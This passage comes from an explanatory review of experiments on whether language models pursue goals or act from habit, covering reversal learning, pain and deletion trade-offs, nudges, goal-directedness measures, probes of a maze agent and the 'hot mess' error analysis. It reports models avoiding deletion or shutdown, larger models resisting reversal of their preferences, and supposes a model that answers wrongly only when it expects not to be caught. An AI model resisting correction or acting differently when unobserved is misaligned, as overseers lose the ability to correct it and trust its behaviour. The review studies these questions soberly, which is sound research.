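| GPT-5.2 | 24.1% | 7.3 | 120 |
| Humans | 49.5% | 2.9 | 137 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 won less often than a player choosing by coin toss, who would win about 125 times. The rules partly explain this, because a player who chooses well soon moves to the next stage, while one who keeps choosing the old favourite stays for the full 16 choices in a stage where that planet usually loses. DeepSeek-V3.2 chose the old planet 19.6 times on average, which is more than 16, so the count must sometimes have continued into a later stage, where the old planet could be the better one again. The average may overstate how often DeepSeek-V3.2 was wrong, but its low number of wins leaves little doubt that it adapted badly.

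The other two models are harder to fault. Suppose a player is 90% sure of having the better planet and then loses. A loss has a probability of 0.2 on the better planet and 0.8 on the worse one, so the player should now be

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.69

or 69% sure, and should stay. After a second loss the figure drops to 36%, and the player should switch. Changing planet after only a quarter of losses is not necessarily a mistake, and humans may have switched too readily. When the stages came in an unpredictable order, all three models stuck with the old planet for longer but also won more often. Gemini-3 Flash then won 136 times, almost as many as the human group.

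To find out why the models were slow to switch, Wang and colleagues fitted a simple learning rule to their choices:

new value = old value + η × (result − old value)

The result is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and η is the learning rate, with separate rates for wins and losses. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the rate was 0.421 after a win but only 0.026 after a loss, so a loss would lower a planet's value from 0.5 to only 0.46. Gemini-3 Flash had a rate of 0.26 after a loss, which would lower the same value to 0.11. Its persistence came more from nearly always choosing the planet with the higher value, even when the difference was small. Wang and colleagues warn that these numbers summarise behaviour and may not correspond to anything inside a model.

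Reversal learning can be used with language models almost unchanged, but only as a test of flexibility. It can't distinguish goals from habits in language models any better than it can in rats. The models also had to answer with a single letter, so they couldn't reason in writing. They might adapt faster if they could.

### Trade-offs involving pain, deletion and favourite topics

The first trade-off tests on language models only described pain, whereas a hermit crab that leaves its shell after a shock has felt the shock. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) asked nine models to earn as many points as possible by choosing 1, 2 or 3, with each number worth that many points. They told the models that choosing 3 would also bring "a momentary feeling of pain", and varied its described intensity from barely noticeable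 to the worst imaginable. In other versions, they told the models that choosing 2 would bring pleasure.

When no pain or pleasure was involved, all nine models chose 3 every time. Four of them (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Command R+, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) made at least one trade-off, meaning that most of their answers switched away from 3 once the pain or pleasure was intense enough. For GPT-4o, each extra step on the ten-point pain scale cut the odds of choosing 3 by about 80%. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided pain at any intensity.

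Keeling and colleagues suspect that safety training explains the blanket avoidance, since developers teach models not to encourage harm. Claude 3 Opus usually refused to play when the pain was "extremely intense" but seldom when it was "excruciating", so it may not have understood the scale as intended. Keeling and colleagues also discuss how models could make the clear trade-offs without being motivated themselves. The models may represent how strongly pain motivates people and use this to imitate a human choice. Because no pain followed any choice, the test cannot yet be interpreted as evidence about what a model wants.

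*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) replaced pain with threats an AI system could actually face, such as deletion, shutdown, less computing power or closer oversight, and pleasure with free time. It tested eight models in six such scenarios. Only five of the 48 model-scenario combinations showed large, orderly changes in choices as the threat or reward grew, and 26 showed no detectable trade-off. GPT-4o's choices varied with intensity in all six scenarios, but GPT-5, its more advanced successor, showed this pattern in fewer.

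Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that current systems lack unified preferences. But the prompt told the models to get as many points as possible, so a model that always chose 3 may just have been pursuing its assigned goal without distraction. Models might also avoid deletion only because a deleted player can't earn more points. To test this, the experimenters announced that the round was the last, which should have removed that reason. The models' choices did not fit the idea that they were just saving themselves for later rounds. Still, no model lost anything by choosing 3, so this version can't yet be interpreted either.

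Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, gave models choices with a small but real consequence, namely which text they would read next. They first asked three Claude models what they would like to talk about. Each model then moved between four virtual rooms containing letters, which it read and answered. One room had letters on its favourite topics, and the others had coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. In some sessions, entering the favourite room came to cost 20 coins and the critical room only 2. In others, entering the favourite room earned 2 coins and the critical room 20. A model with no preference would read about 25% of its letters in the favourite room. The actual averages were:

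| Model | No coins | Favourite room costs most | Favourite room pays least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26% | 27% | 19% |

Opus 4 mostly did what it had said it would like to do, and kept some of that preference when acting on it became expensive. Sonnet 4 started with the strongest preference but lost nearly all of it once coins were involved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet spent much of the reward sessions going in and out of the critical room and collected an average of 1,150 coins.

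It is unclear why the models collected coins, which bought only entry to rooms and, in the reward sessions, bought nothing. A model may collect them because it takes a running total as a hint about its task, or because training rewarded collecting. A useful test would be to make the coins worthless without telling the model. If it tried to spend them, found them worthless and still kept collecting, habit would become a more likely explanation. Some of the behaviour also came from poor memory. The program kept only the last 100 actions, and both Sonnet models often stopped exploring because they wrongly concluded that they had read every letter.

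Tagliabue and Dung also gave four models a 42-question wellbeing survey, scored from 42 to 294, and added details that should have made no difference. Opus 4 averaged 178 normally and 204 when it had to put its answers in a block of computer code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 210 to 253 when an unrelated conversation between two people came before each question. Scores varied little between repeats of the same version of the survey, so these shifts were not random fluctuations. The shifts make it unwise to treat a single set of answers as a report of a stable state. Nobody made the same small changes to the room experiment, so the preferences found there might be just as fragile.

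Trade-off tests that give models a real choice of activity can be adapted. Any penalty must affect something the agent has already worked for, and the agent's preference must stay the same when the test is reworded.

### When small cues outweigh the outcome

A nudge is a feature of how options appear, such as a preselected choice, that steers people without changing what they can choose. Cherep et al. (2026) gave language models a game about nudges that was designed for people (*AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*). The player picks one of several baskets of prizes. The player knows the value of each kind of prize, but the number of each kind in a basket is hidden, and the player loses points for uncovering a number.

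Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) explain in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* that the default in an earlier version of the study is the basket with the most prizes, regardless of their value. The default is often good, but sometimes another basket is better. For example, if apples are worth 20 points and pears 10, a basket with three apples and six pears has nine prizes and is worth 120 points, while one with six apples and one pear has only seven prizes but is worth 130.

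Dolan (2026), in *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*, reports results for 14 models. People accepted the default about 88% of the time, and several models did so 99% to 100% of the time. People took a random basket suggested early in the game 35% of the time, and many models took it much more often. When the suggestion came late, people took it 25% of the time, but some models did so only 7% to 13% of the time. Making the less useful information cheaper to uncover swayed 57% of people, and it swayed most models 83% to 100% of the time.

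Scores could hide this. In the earlier study, four quite different models all averaged 179.54 points when they had a default to accept, as they would if they had all accepted it every time. People averaged about 175, so an observer who looked only at points would have thought the models were choosing wisely.

The game can be adapted for language models. People played it on a clickable grid, which the researchers turned into a text table with commands for the models. But it measures sensitivity to cues, not whether an agent has a goal. Following a cue regardless of the outcome resembles habit, though nobody has shown that these models learned to accept defaults because doing so had been rewarded. Models that spent more computation on reasoning were better at resisting unhelpful nudges, but they cost an estimated 30 to 100 times as much to run as a standard model.

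Such strong reactions could easily spoil a devaluation test. In the workshop, an agent might prefer the glass machine because the prompt lists it first, or because its name sounds more useful. Swapping names and order between copies would balance out these preferences. The experimenter could also mark the copper machine as the default after copper parts became worthless. If the agent went back to making copper parts, the label would be affecting its choice more than the credits were.

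## What behaviour cannot show, and what a model's internal activity adds

An agent that keeps making worthless copper parts may be acting from habit, may have lost track of the price, or may be pursuing another goal that the parts serve. The experimenter counts the same number of parts in each case. To distinguish between such explanations, some researchers have worked out how much behaviour can reveal in principle, and others have started to examine the model's internal activity.

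### Describing a system as if it had goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett contrasted two ways of predicting what a thing will do. We can take the physical stance and work from what the thing is made of and the laws of physics, or we can take the intentional stance, treating it as a rational agent and predicting that it will do what makes sense given its beliefs and desires. Dennett held that the intentional stance is justified wherever it helps to predict behaviour.

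*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a curve, which saying that the stone wants to reach the ground would not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "switch the heating on when it's cold" and "keep the room at the right temperature" are about equally simple descriptions. A mechanical description of a neural network that plays Go would be an enormous list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot.

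Orseau and colleagues turned this comparison into a calculation. A "device" explanation is a rule for how the system reacts to what is in front of it. An "agent" explanation is a goal that the system pursues with some degree of competence. If an observer starts with no preference between them, then

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

where *A* is the probability of the observed actions if the system is an agent, averaged over the goals it might have, and *D* is their probability if it is a device, averaged over the possible rules.

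They tried this on a triangle moving around a small simulated world with walls and four coloured balloons. The triangle could be explained as a device, which reacted only to the cell in front of it and its own last move, or as an agent, which had the goal of reaching one of the balloons. When the triangle went round in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation was more than 200 million times as probable as the agent explanation. When it went straight to a balloon, the agent explanation was over 900 times as probable. The triangle still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because a device would hardly ever have got there.

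This comparison resembles the one between goal-directed and habitual behaviour, but it can't replace a devaluation test. Orseau and colleagues accept that a Go network can count as an agent even if it only reacts to the position on the board, so a rat acting purely from habit could count as one too.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better an observer can predict a system's decisions by supposing that it pursues a particular goal. Their measure, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is

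MEG = max over β of E[ Σ ( log p(d | s, β) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here *d* is a decision, *s* is what the system observes when it decides, and *n* is the number of options. The number β measures competence. At zero the system chooses at random, and as β rises it picks the best option more reliably. The term p(d | s, β) is the probability that a system with that goal and competence would make the decision. The sum runs over all the decisions in a task, and E is the average over what the system actually does. The observer uses whichever β predicts best, so a system with low competence can still score above zero.

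Suppose a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The β that predicts this best gives a probability of 0.8 to each move towards the cheese and 0.2 to each move away. With natural logarithms, the average log probability is

0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50

A coin toss would give log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that wandered at random would score 0. One that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and so would one that always ran away from it, because its behaviour is just as predictable from where the cheese is. The maximum score grows with the number of decisions, so scores from tasks of different lengths are not comparable.

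An observer who doesn't know the goal can try many goals and keep the one that best predicts the behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues did this with a simulated agent whose goal was to reach any square in a strip, and they varied the strip's length from one to four squares. As the strip got longer, the score for the true goal fell, because more ways of moving would have succeeded, while the score for the best-fitting goal stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest squares, so its goal seemed to be to reach only those.

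The same problem arises in telling means from ends. Suppose the agent repairing the payment system can affect the payments only through the tool it built to replay them. A theorem by MacDermott and colleagues then implies that its behaviour fits the goal of getting the tool into a certain state at least as well as it fits the goal of repairing the payments. An observer therefore can't tell from this behaviour whether the tool is a means or has become an end.

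The measure also depends on which outcomes the observer considers. Any system that behaves in a fixed way gets the maximum score if its goal is taken to be doing exactly what it does, so MacDermott and colleagues see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. If the observer leaves out the outcome the system's behaviour is directed towards, the score may be misleadingly low.

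### What past behaviour leaves open

Someone who wants bread may walk to a bakery that closed last week because they believe it is still open. An observer who knows either the goal or the belief can infer the other. As *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out, researchers can usually guess what an animal wants, but a language model's goals and beliefs are often both uncertain. The model may also lack the skill to do what it is trying to do.

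Even if the goal is certain and the skill is perfect, behaviour in one setting doesn't determine behaviour in another. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove this for an AI that always chooses what it expects to serve its goal best, and that has correct beliefs about what its actions do in the setting where researchers observe it. They imagine a medical AI choosing between two treatments for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. The AI has learned exactly how often each treatment works. Then some patients start taking another drug, which fixes their blood pressure at one particular level. Two incompatible sets of beliefs about the disease fit everything the AI has seen, and they lead to opposite choices:

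| | Treatment A works | Treatment B works |
|---|---|---|
| All patients so far | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the other drug, if the AI has one set of beliefs | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the other drug, if it has the rival set | 80% | 40% |

In this simple case, an observer can be sure that the AI won't choose treatment A only if

P_B(works, level) + P_A(fails, level) > 1

where "level" means that the patient already had the blood pressure which the drug now produces. In the example the two probabilities are 0.4 and 0.2, far short of 1. If nearly all earlier patients had had that blood pressure, the probabilities might have been 0.8 and 0.6, and the observer could have ruled treatment A out. Prediction works when the new setting closely resembles what the observer has already seen.

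Bellot and colleagues also show that if the AI learns that something about its patients has changed, but the nature of the change is unspecified, its past behaviour rules out nothing. Predictions get weaker still if the AI is pursuing a substitute for the measured outcome, such as its own notion of recovery. Observing the AI in several settings narrows the possibilities. This is a good reason to change an agent's circumstances deliberately, as a devaluation test does. By the same reasoning, an agent that researchers have only watched following instructions may behave unpredictably when it has none.

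### Is goal-directedness a property of the system?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue, more radically, that a goal-directedness score describes how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of the system itself. Dennett's approach allows several interpretations of the same behaviour to be equally valid, provided that each predicts well in its own context. In their view, anyone who relies on it therefore can't claim to have found a property of the mouse itself. The score also depends on simplifying assumptions. For example, a formal model that treats each mouse as acting alone leaves out the judgement a mouse has to make when it sees another walk away from the cheese, which could be bluffing or just have a poor sense of smell.

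Rajcic and Søgaard do not think that looking inside a model solves the problem either. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to detect goal-directedness from the internals of trained networks. Rajcic and Søgaard object that two systems can pursue the same goal by completely different internal means. A goal can also depend partly on the outside world, as when a mouse finds cheese by searching for something yellow. They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier given a network's weights did no better than chance at identifying which task it had learned.

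A good reply is that a measurement can depend on a frame of reference and still be right or wrong within it. A car has one speed relative to the road and another relative to a passing train, and neither depends on anyone's opinion. Similarly, once a researcher has specified two candidate goals and a set of situations, it is a matter of fact which goal predicts the behaviour better. Experiments can also answer many questions about exactly what a mouse wants. If it runs as eagerly to yellow soap as to cheese, it wasn't looking only for cheese. And in the theory of Orseau and colleagues, an observer's initial leanings soon stop mattering as evidence accumulates.

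The experiment with the 1,000 networks only weakly supports the larger claim, because separately trained networks can do the same computation with their parts in a different order. A failed comparison of their raw weights doesn't show that nobody can read a single network's activity. Rajcic and Søgaard are willing to accept goal-directedness scores as practical tools, but their argument does show that a score means very little without a list of the goals and situations it compares.

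### A language model in a maze

Arghal and colleagues presented *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They studied both the behaviour and the internal activity of one agent, GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model with public weights. The prompt told it to reach a goal in a maze in as few steps as possible. At each step it received a text map showing the walls, its own position and the goal, and it reasoned briefly before moving up, down, left or right.

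The mazes were square grids with sides of 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 cells and six densities of wall, from an open room to a maze with no circular routes. Arghal and colleagues generated ten grids for each combination of size and density, 300 in all, and ran the agent ten times on each. They used an ordinary search program to work out the best moves for comparison. In trials with hidden cells, the models, including the much stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking, kept retracing their steps and walking into known dead ends. This would have made it hard to tell poor navigation from weak pursuit of the goal, so the researchers always showed the agent the whole map.

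The agent made the optimal move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. It did so 100% of the time in open rooms and 67% in the densest mazes. A system with a goal and limited skill would behave this way, but a set of learned reactions could also work less well in harder mazes.

Arghal and colleagues then reflected the grids, rotated them by 90 degrees, transposed them, or swapped the start and the goal, which kept them equally difficult. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to performance. This is evidence against a crude habit, such as a preference for moving right, but it doesn't test what the agent would do if reaching the goal lost its value.

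The most interesting results involved keys the agent did not need. When a locked door blocked the way and the agent had to fetch a key first, it succeeded every time. When the experimenters removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. In grids with two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it, the agent collected the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of runs in these grids, compared with 76% in matching grids without a key.

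Arghal and colleagues suggest that the agent collected keys because it had learned to associate them with progress in games, and that the instruction to reach the goal didn't always override this association. The agent may also have made some of the detours because it misapplied the prompt. Even when there was no door, the prompt described how keys and doors work and stressed that the agent must pick up the key before it could open the door. Neither explanation requires the agent to have had its own goal of collecting keys.

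The 75% figure also needs a baseline. On open ground, about half of all directions lead nearer to any given cell, so many stray moves would go towards the key by chance. Stray moves were also few, since 97% of moves in those grids were optimal. An experimenter could separate the explanations by removing the passage about keys from the prompt, or by replacing the key with an unfamiliar object that the prompt describes in the same words.

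### Reading the agent's map and plans

While a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a specified piece of information from these numbers. Arghal and colleagues used probes to reconstruct the agent's internal map of the maze:

1. They recorded activations just before the agent started reasoning and again just before it gave its move.
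2. They combined the activations with the coordinates of one cell and trained a probe to say whether the cell held the agent, the goal, a wall or open space.
3. On new grids, they ran the probe on every cell in turn and assembled the answers into a map.

A probe that could only add up weighted activations got 39% of cells right on the 11-cell grids. A slightly more complex probe got 76% right there and about 70% across all sizes. Its maps were blurred, almost always marking the goal's true cell as a goal but also marking several neighbouring cells. The maps showed walls poorly, but the single best guess for the goal or the agent was less than two steps off on average, even on the largest grids.

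Further probes estimated the distance to the goal and the agent's next ten moves. Reasoning changed what they could read:

| Information | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of a cell, correct | 75% | 60% |
| Next move, correct | 42% | 66% |
| Distance to the goal, average error | 3.2 steps | 2.7 steps |

Before the agent reasoned, the probe predicted all of the next five moves correctly in 7% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is an easy baseline to beat because paths often continue in a straight line, but the activations still seem to contain some information about moves the agent hasn't yet made. After the agent reasoned, the probe predicted the next few moves more accurately and longer sequences less accurately. Arghal and colleagues interpret this as a shift from a broad picture of the maze towards choosing the next step.

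The maps offer a way to identify false beliefs. Arghal and colleagues checked whether each move would have been optimal if the decoded map had been the real maze. On average, 58% of the agent's mistakes were optimal moves on its decoded map. They conclude that a substantial fraction of its failures came from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

That conclusion is plausible, but the results don't establish it. On open ground, two of the four possible moves often bring the agent closer to a target, so some mistakes would match a wrong map by chance. If the agent had been following the decoded maps, its moves should also have fitted them better than they fitted the real mazes, but they fitted the real mazes slightly better at every grid size. The probe probably introduced errors that were not in the agent's internal map. Allowing several possible positions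 for the agent and the goal improved the fit, but this makes any sequence of moves easier to match.

### Decodable information need not be used

A probe may read information from a model's activations that has no effect on what the model does, just as a doctor can read a patient's age from an X-ray of the hand, though that information plays no part in how the hand works. To test whether the information affects behaviour, researchers change the activations and observe what the model does.

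Arghal and colleagues ran the model on a second grid, with the agent or the goal in a different place, and copied activations from that run into the original one. If the agent was using the copied information, its move should have changed to suit the second grid. Replacing activations in a single layer didn't change the move in any of 456 attempts. Replacing them in all layers did, but doing this to the part of the text that contains the map is almost the same as giving the model a different map. The information may be spread over many layers, in which case changing one would have little effect.

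An overlapping team studied the same model further in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), analysing 3,194 decisions in a single grid with a key and a door. Before the model began reasoning, probes could identify with complete accuracy whether the agent was carrying the key and whether the door was open, and could nearly always locate the agent to within one cell. The agent still made poor moves. In three cases described in the paper, the model chose to move in a direction even though, when asked, it correctly answered that a wall blocked the way.

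They also tried to infer from the agent's moves how much it valued each position, and combined these values with the decoded beliefs. After reasoning, the agent's moves were more consistent with its decoded beliefs, even though those beliefs had become vaguer. This result is tentative because the inferred values predicted only 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% after, when random guessing would get 25%. Vaguer beliefs could also reduce the apparent inconsistency by themselves, because averaging over many possible positions makes the four moves look more alike.

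The written reasoning had a much clearer effect. When Okcu and colleagues showed the model the map from one decision and part of its reasoning from another, it gave the move that went with the reasoning an average probability of 60% to 67%, and the move it had originally made on that map only 13% to 17%. They could predict how firmly the model had settled on a move from its activations near the end of the reasoning, but they could hardly control the move by editing those activations. Pushing the activations in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as pushing them in a random direction.

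These failures don't prove that the model ignores the information, since other edits might work. But finding a goal's location in the activations is not enough to show that this information guides the agent. Nor is it evidence of a desire. The prompt contained a map with the goal marked on it, so any model that processed the map well would encode the goal's location, even if it had been told to avoid the goal. In Heyes and Dickinson's terms for animals, the probes found something like beliefs about the maze, while the desire to reach the goal came from the prompt. Neither study concerned a self-directed goal.

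### Why internal evidence needs behaviour

Philosophers Daniel Friedman and Eamon Duede argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (2026) that probes have a deeper limitation. Their main example is belief. Researchers train a probe to separate true statements from false ones, and if it succeeds, they infer that the model represents truth. But many true statements are also reasonable or widely believed by experts, and the probe might have picked up one of those properties instead. An earlier probe of this kind, trained on affirmative statements, failed when other researchers tested it on negated ones.

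Even a probe that tracks what a model treats as true might not have found a belief, because the model might only accept the claim. A lawyer can accept for the length of a trial that a client is innocent without believing it. The lawyer's conduct in court is consistent with both, so telling them apart requires a change of circumstances. Belief should respond to new evidence and stay much the same across contexts, whereas acceptance varies with what is at stake. Friedman and Duede argue that current probes are too coarse to make this distinction, so researchers have to vary the evidence and the stakes and observe what the model does. They suspect that identifying desires also requires observing how a system chooses between options in different environments.

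Two comparisons from neuroscience show how observing behaviour can guide the study of mechanisms. Studying a single ostrich feather would not reveal that birds fly, but someone who has watched birds fly can ask what feathers contribute. Some fish use weak electric fields to find objects in the dark, and biologists had studied how they respond to electrical signals that cover the whole body. The biologists learned only by watching the fish hunt that such signals mainly come from other fish, while prey produce signals that cover a much smaller area. When they applied these smaller signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

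The argument is especially strong for self-directed goals. Arghal and colleagues could train their probes because they knew what was in every cell of every grid. To train a probe for self-directed goals, researchers would need examples of agents with and without such goals, and they would first have to sort those agents by behaviour. If they sorted the agents wrongly, the probe would learn the wrong distinction, even if it reproduced their labels accurately.

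Friedman and Duede don't reject work on internal activity, and it could help where behaviour is ambiguous. Suppose the agent in the workshop fails a devaluation test by continuing to make copper parts. If the experimenter could use a probe to decode copper's new price from the agent's activations, it would be less likely that the agent had lost track of the price. The experimenter could then alter the encoded price and observe what the agent sold and which machine it ran. If the alteration changed what the agent sold but not which machine it ran, habit would be a much better explanation than ignorance.

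## Comparisons across models: do goals become steadier as capability grows?

A probe or a devaluation test examines one model at a time, but finding out whether goals become steadier with capability requires comparing weaker systems with stronger ones. An early comparison relied entirely on opinion. In 2023 the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein asked 14 scientists to help rank animals, people, organisations and machines. The more intelligent one group of judges considered something, the less coherent another group tended to consider it.

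Sohl-Dickstein's hot mess theory predicts this pattern. If the theory is right, a highly intelligent AI is unlikely to pursue one wrong goal relentlessly. The theory also conflicts with Soares's argument that skill at long tasks brings more of the steering he calls wanting.

### The survey

Four of the scientists listed 60 machine learning models, living things, well-known people and institutions. Five judges then ranked the entries by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. None of the judges knew the hypothesis. Within the machine learning models, the living things and the institutions, entries judged more intelligent tended to be judged less coherent. At the same estimated intelligence, the machine learning models were judged far less coherent than the living things.

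The judges mostly agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, perhaps because the coherence question had three parts: how well a single fixed utility function explains a thing's behaviour, how well the behaviour fits a consistent set of goals, and how far the thing is from being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior".

Critics object that these are different properties. A thermostat does well on the first part because it has only one thing to do. A large company does badly because it has many goals, such as selling phones and lobbying governments, but it may pursue them all efficiently. It would be a hot mess if one department kept undoing another's work. The survey may therefore have found only that more intelligent things pursue more goals, and more complicated ones.

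Sohl-Dickstein adds that people may not understand what clever creatures are doing. A crow could be as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less so because we can explain fewer of its actions. A less coherent agent may also be more effective, since effectiveness is roughly an agent's total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. For example, an agent with 100 units of capability that applies only 30% of them coherently applies 30 units to its goal, compared with 8 for an agent that has 10 units and applies 80%.

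### Splitting error into bias and variance

Sohl-Dickstein later joined a team that replaced the opinions with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task many times and split their error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely its answers scatter around their own average. The share of the error that comes from scatter is

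error incoherence = variance / error

Suppose the right answer is 10. One model always answers 12. Its average is off by 2, so its squared bias is 4, and its variance is 0. Another model answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half. Its average is 10, so its bias is 0, but every answer is 2 away from that average, so its variance is 4. Both models have a total error of 4. Error incoherence is the share of that error that comes from variance, so it is 0/4 = 0 for the first model and 4/4 = 1 for the second. Hägele and colleagues compare the first kind of failure to the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal and the second to an industrial accident.

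The tests, run in the summer of 2025, covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3. Each model usually made at least 30 attempts at each question. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixed bugs in real software, and answered questions on topics such as being disconnected.

On every task, variance made up a larger share of the models' error when they reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions take more reasoning, so difficulty alone might have explained this. To check, Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts that ran longer than the median were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent.

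This still doesn't show that long reasoning makes a model erratic. Critics point out that a long argument can make more wrong answers look plausible than a short one can, so the incoherence could come from the question rather than the model. Giving the models a larger reasoning budget also slightly reduced error incoherence for all of them except Sonnet 4. When a model reasons for longer without a larger budget, it may be because it has lost track of the problem.

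Averaging several attempts also helped. With o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts averaged, so averaging four would cut it to a quarter. Averaging can't help once an agent has done something it can't undo, such as deleting a file.

### Larger models and the synthetic optimiser

The effect of model size on how consistent errors were depended on question difficulty. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, were more accurate on general knowledge questions of every difficulty. On easy questions, they also made more consistent errors than smaller models did. On the hardest questions, their errors were as inconsistent as those of smaller models or more so, although this trend was noisy.

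Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch to imitate an optimiser, a program that searches for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. The bowl curves up to 50 times more sharply in some directions than in others, so the steepest way down rarely points straight at the bottom. Each network learned to predict the program's next step from the current position. It then had to descend from a new starting point using its own predictions, with each step starting where the last one ended.

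Larger networks ended with less error, but their bias fell faster than their variance, so variance made up a growing share of the remaining error. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right target faster than they learned to follow a long path to it reliably. This is the clearest experimental support for the hot mess theory, but it comes from networks that had only one target to learn. If a small network always stops short on the same side of the bowl, the cause is a lack of skill, not a preference for that spot. The experiment therefore can't show how size affects a model choosing between two goals.

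### The dispute over "incoherence"

In ordinary usage, an incoherent agent contradicts itself or undoes its own work. Error incoherence is different, because it measures the share of an agent's error that comes from variance. If an agent passes a test in one of the software tasks 9 times out of 10, its error is 0.1, its squared bias is 0.01 and its variance is 0.09, so its error incoherence is 0.9. An agent that passes once in 10 attempts has an error of 0.9, a squared bias of 0.81 and the same variance of 0.09, so its error incoherence is only 0.1. For a single pass-or-fail test, error incoherence equals the pass rate, so the better agent is rated more incoherent.

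Critics also say that the measure reveals little about rare errors, which could be the most dangerous. A model might give the right answer, 10, in 99 attempts out of 100 and answer 30 in the other. Its total error is again 4, of which 3.96 is variance, so its error incoherence is 0.99. That figure would be the same whether the 30 was an accident or a deliberate answer that the model gives only when it expects not to be caught.

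The authors replied that a model secretly pursuing a goal would keep bringing about the same unwanted outcome, which would count as bias. That is true if the test includes cases where the model acts on its goal, and if the model acts consistently in those cases. They also argued that predicting what the remaining failures will look like is worthwhile, because developers work hard to reduce total error but not to change its make-up.

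Hägele and colleagues accepted that the word "incoherence" had confused people and that some of their writing overstated the implications for superintelligent systems. In their revised blog post, they write "error incoherence" instead and describe its relation to model intelligence as "inconsistent". They present the results as one piece of evidence that future failures may resemble accidents, and add that models may still coherently pursue badly chosen goals that developers trained into them. Their method requires a known right answer, so it is of limited use for studying hidden or open-ended goals.

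The measure has a further limitation for self-directed goals. It compares separate attempts, and these can differ widely even when the goal within each one is steady. Suppose ten copies of the idle shop agent each take up a project. One compiles the history of the software, another redesigns the logo, a third catalogues old complaints, and each keeps returning to its own project for a week. The outcomes would vary greatly between copies, although every copy was persistent.

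### Do preferences become more consistent?

Researchers can study preferences without knowing a right answer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to answer A or B, and the researchers swapped the order of the options to balance out any bias towards one position.

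They then looked for cycles, as when a model prefers a parrot to a bicycle, a bicycle to a guitar and a guitar to a parrot. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options. The share of cycles in the models' choices fell sharply as their scores on a general knowledge test rose, and it was below 1% for the largest models.

Mazeika and colleagues also fitted a value to each outcome, with some random fluctuation:

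P(x over y) = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) )

Here μ is an outcome's average value to the model, σ² measures how much that value fluctuates, and Φ turns the result into a probability using the bell curve. If the parrot has an average value of 1, the bicycle has 0, and both have a σ² of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot with a probability of Φ(1) = 0.84. The formula predicted larger models' choices more accurately than smaller models' choices. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted value more than 60% of the time. Larger models were also less willing to accept a future reversal of their strong preferences, though Mazeika and colleagues did not find that they actively resisted such changes.

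Some of the apparent preferences may come from forcing a choice. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) had a model rate similar comparisons on a scale. A ranking of countries appeared when the scale had no neutral midpoint, but the scores were much more uniform when it had one.

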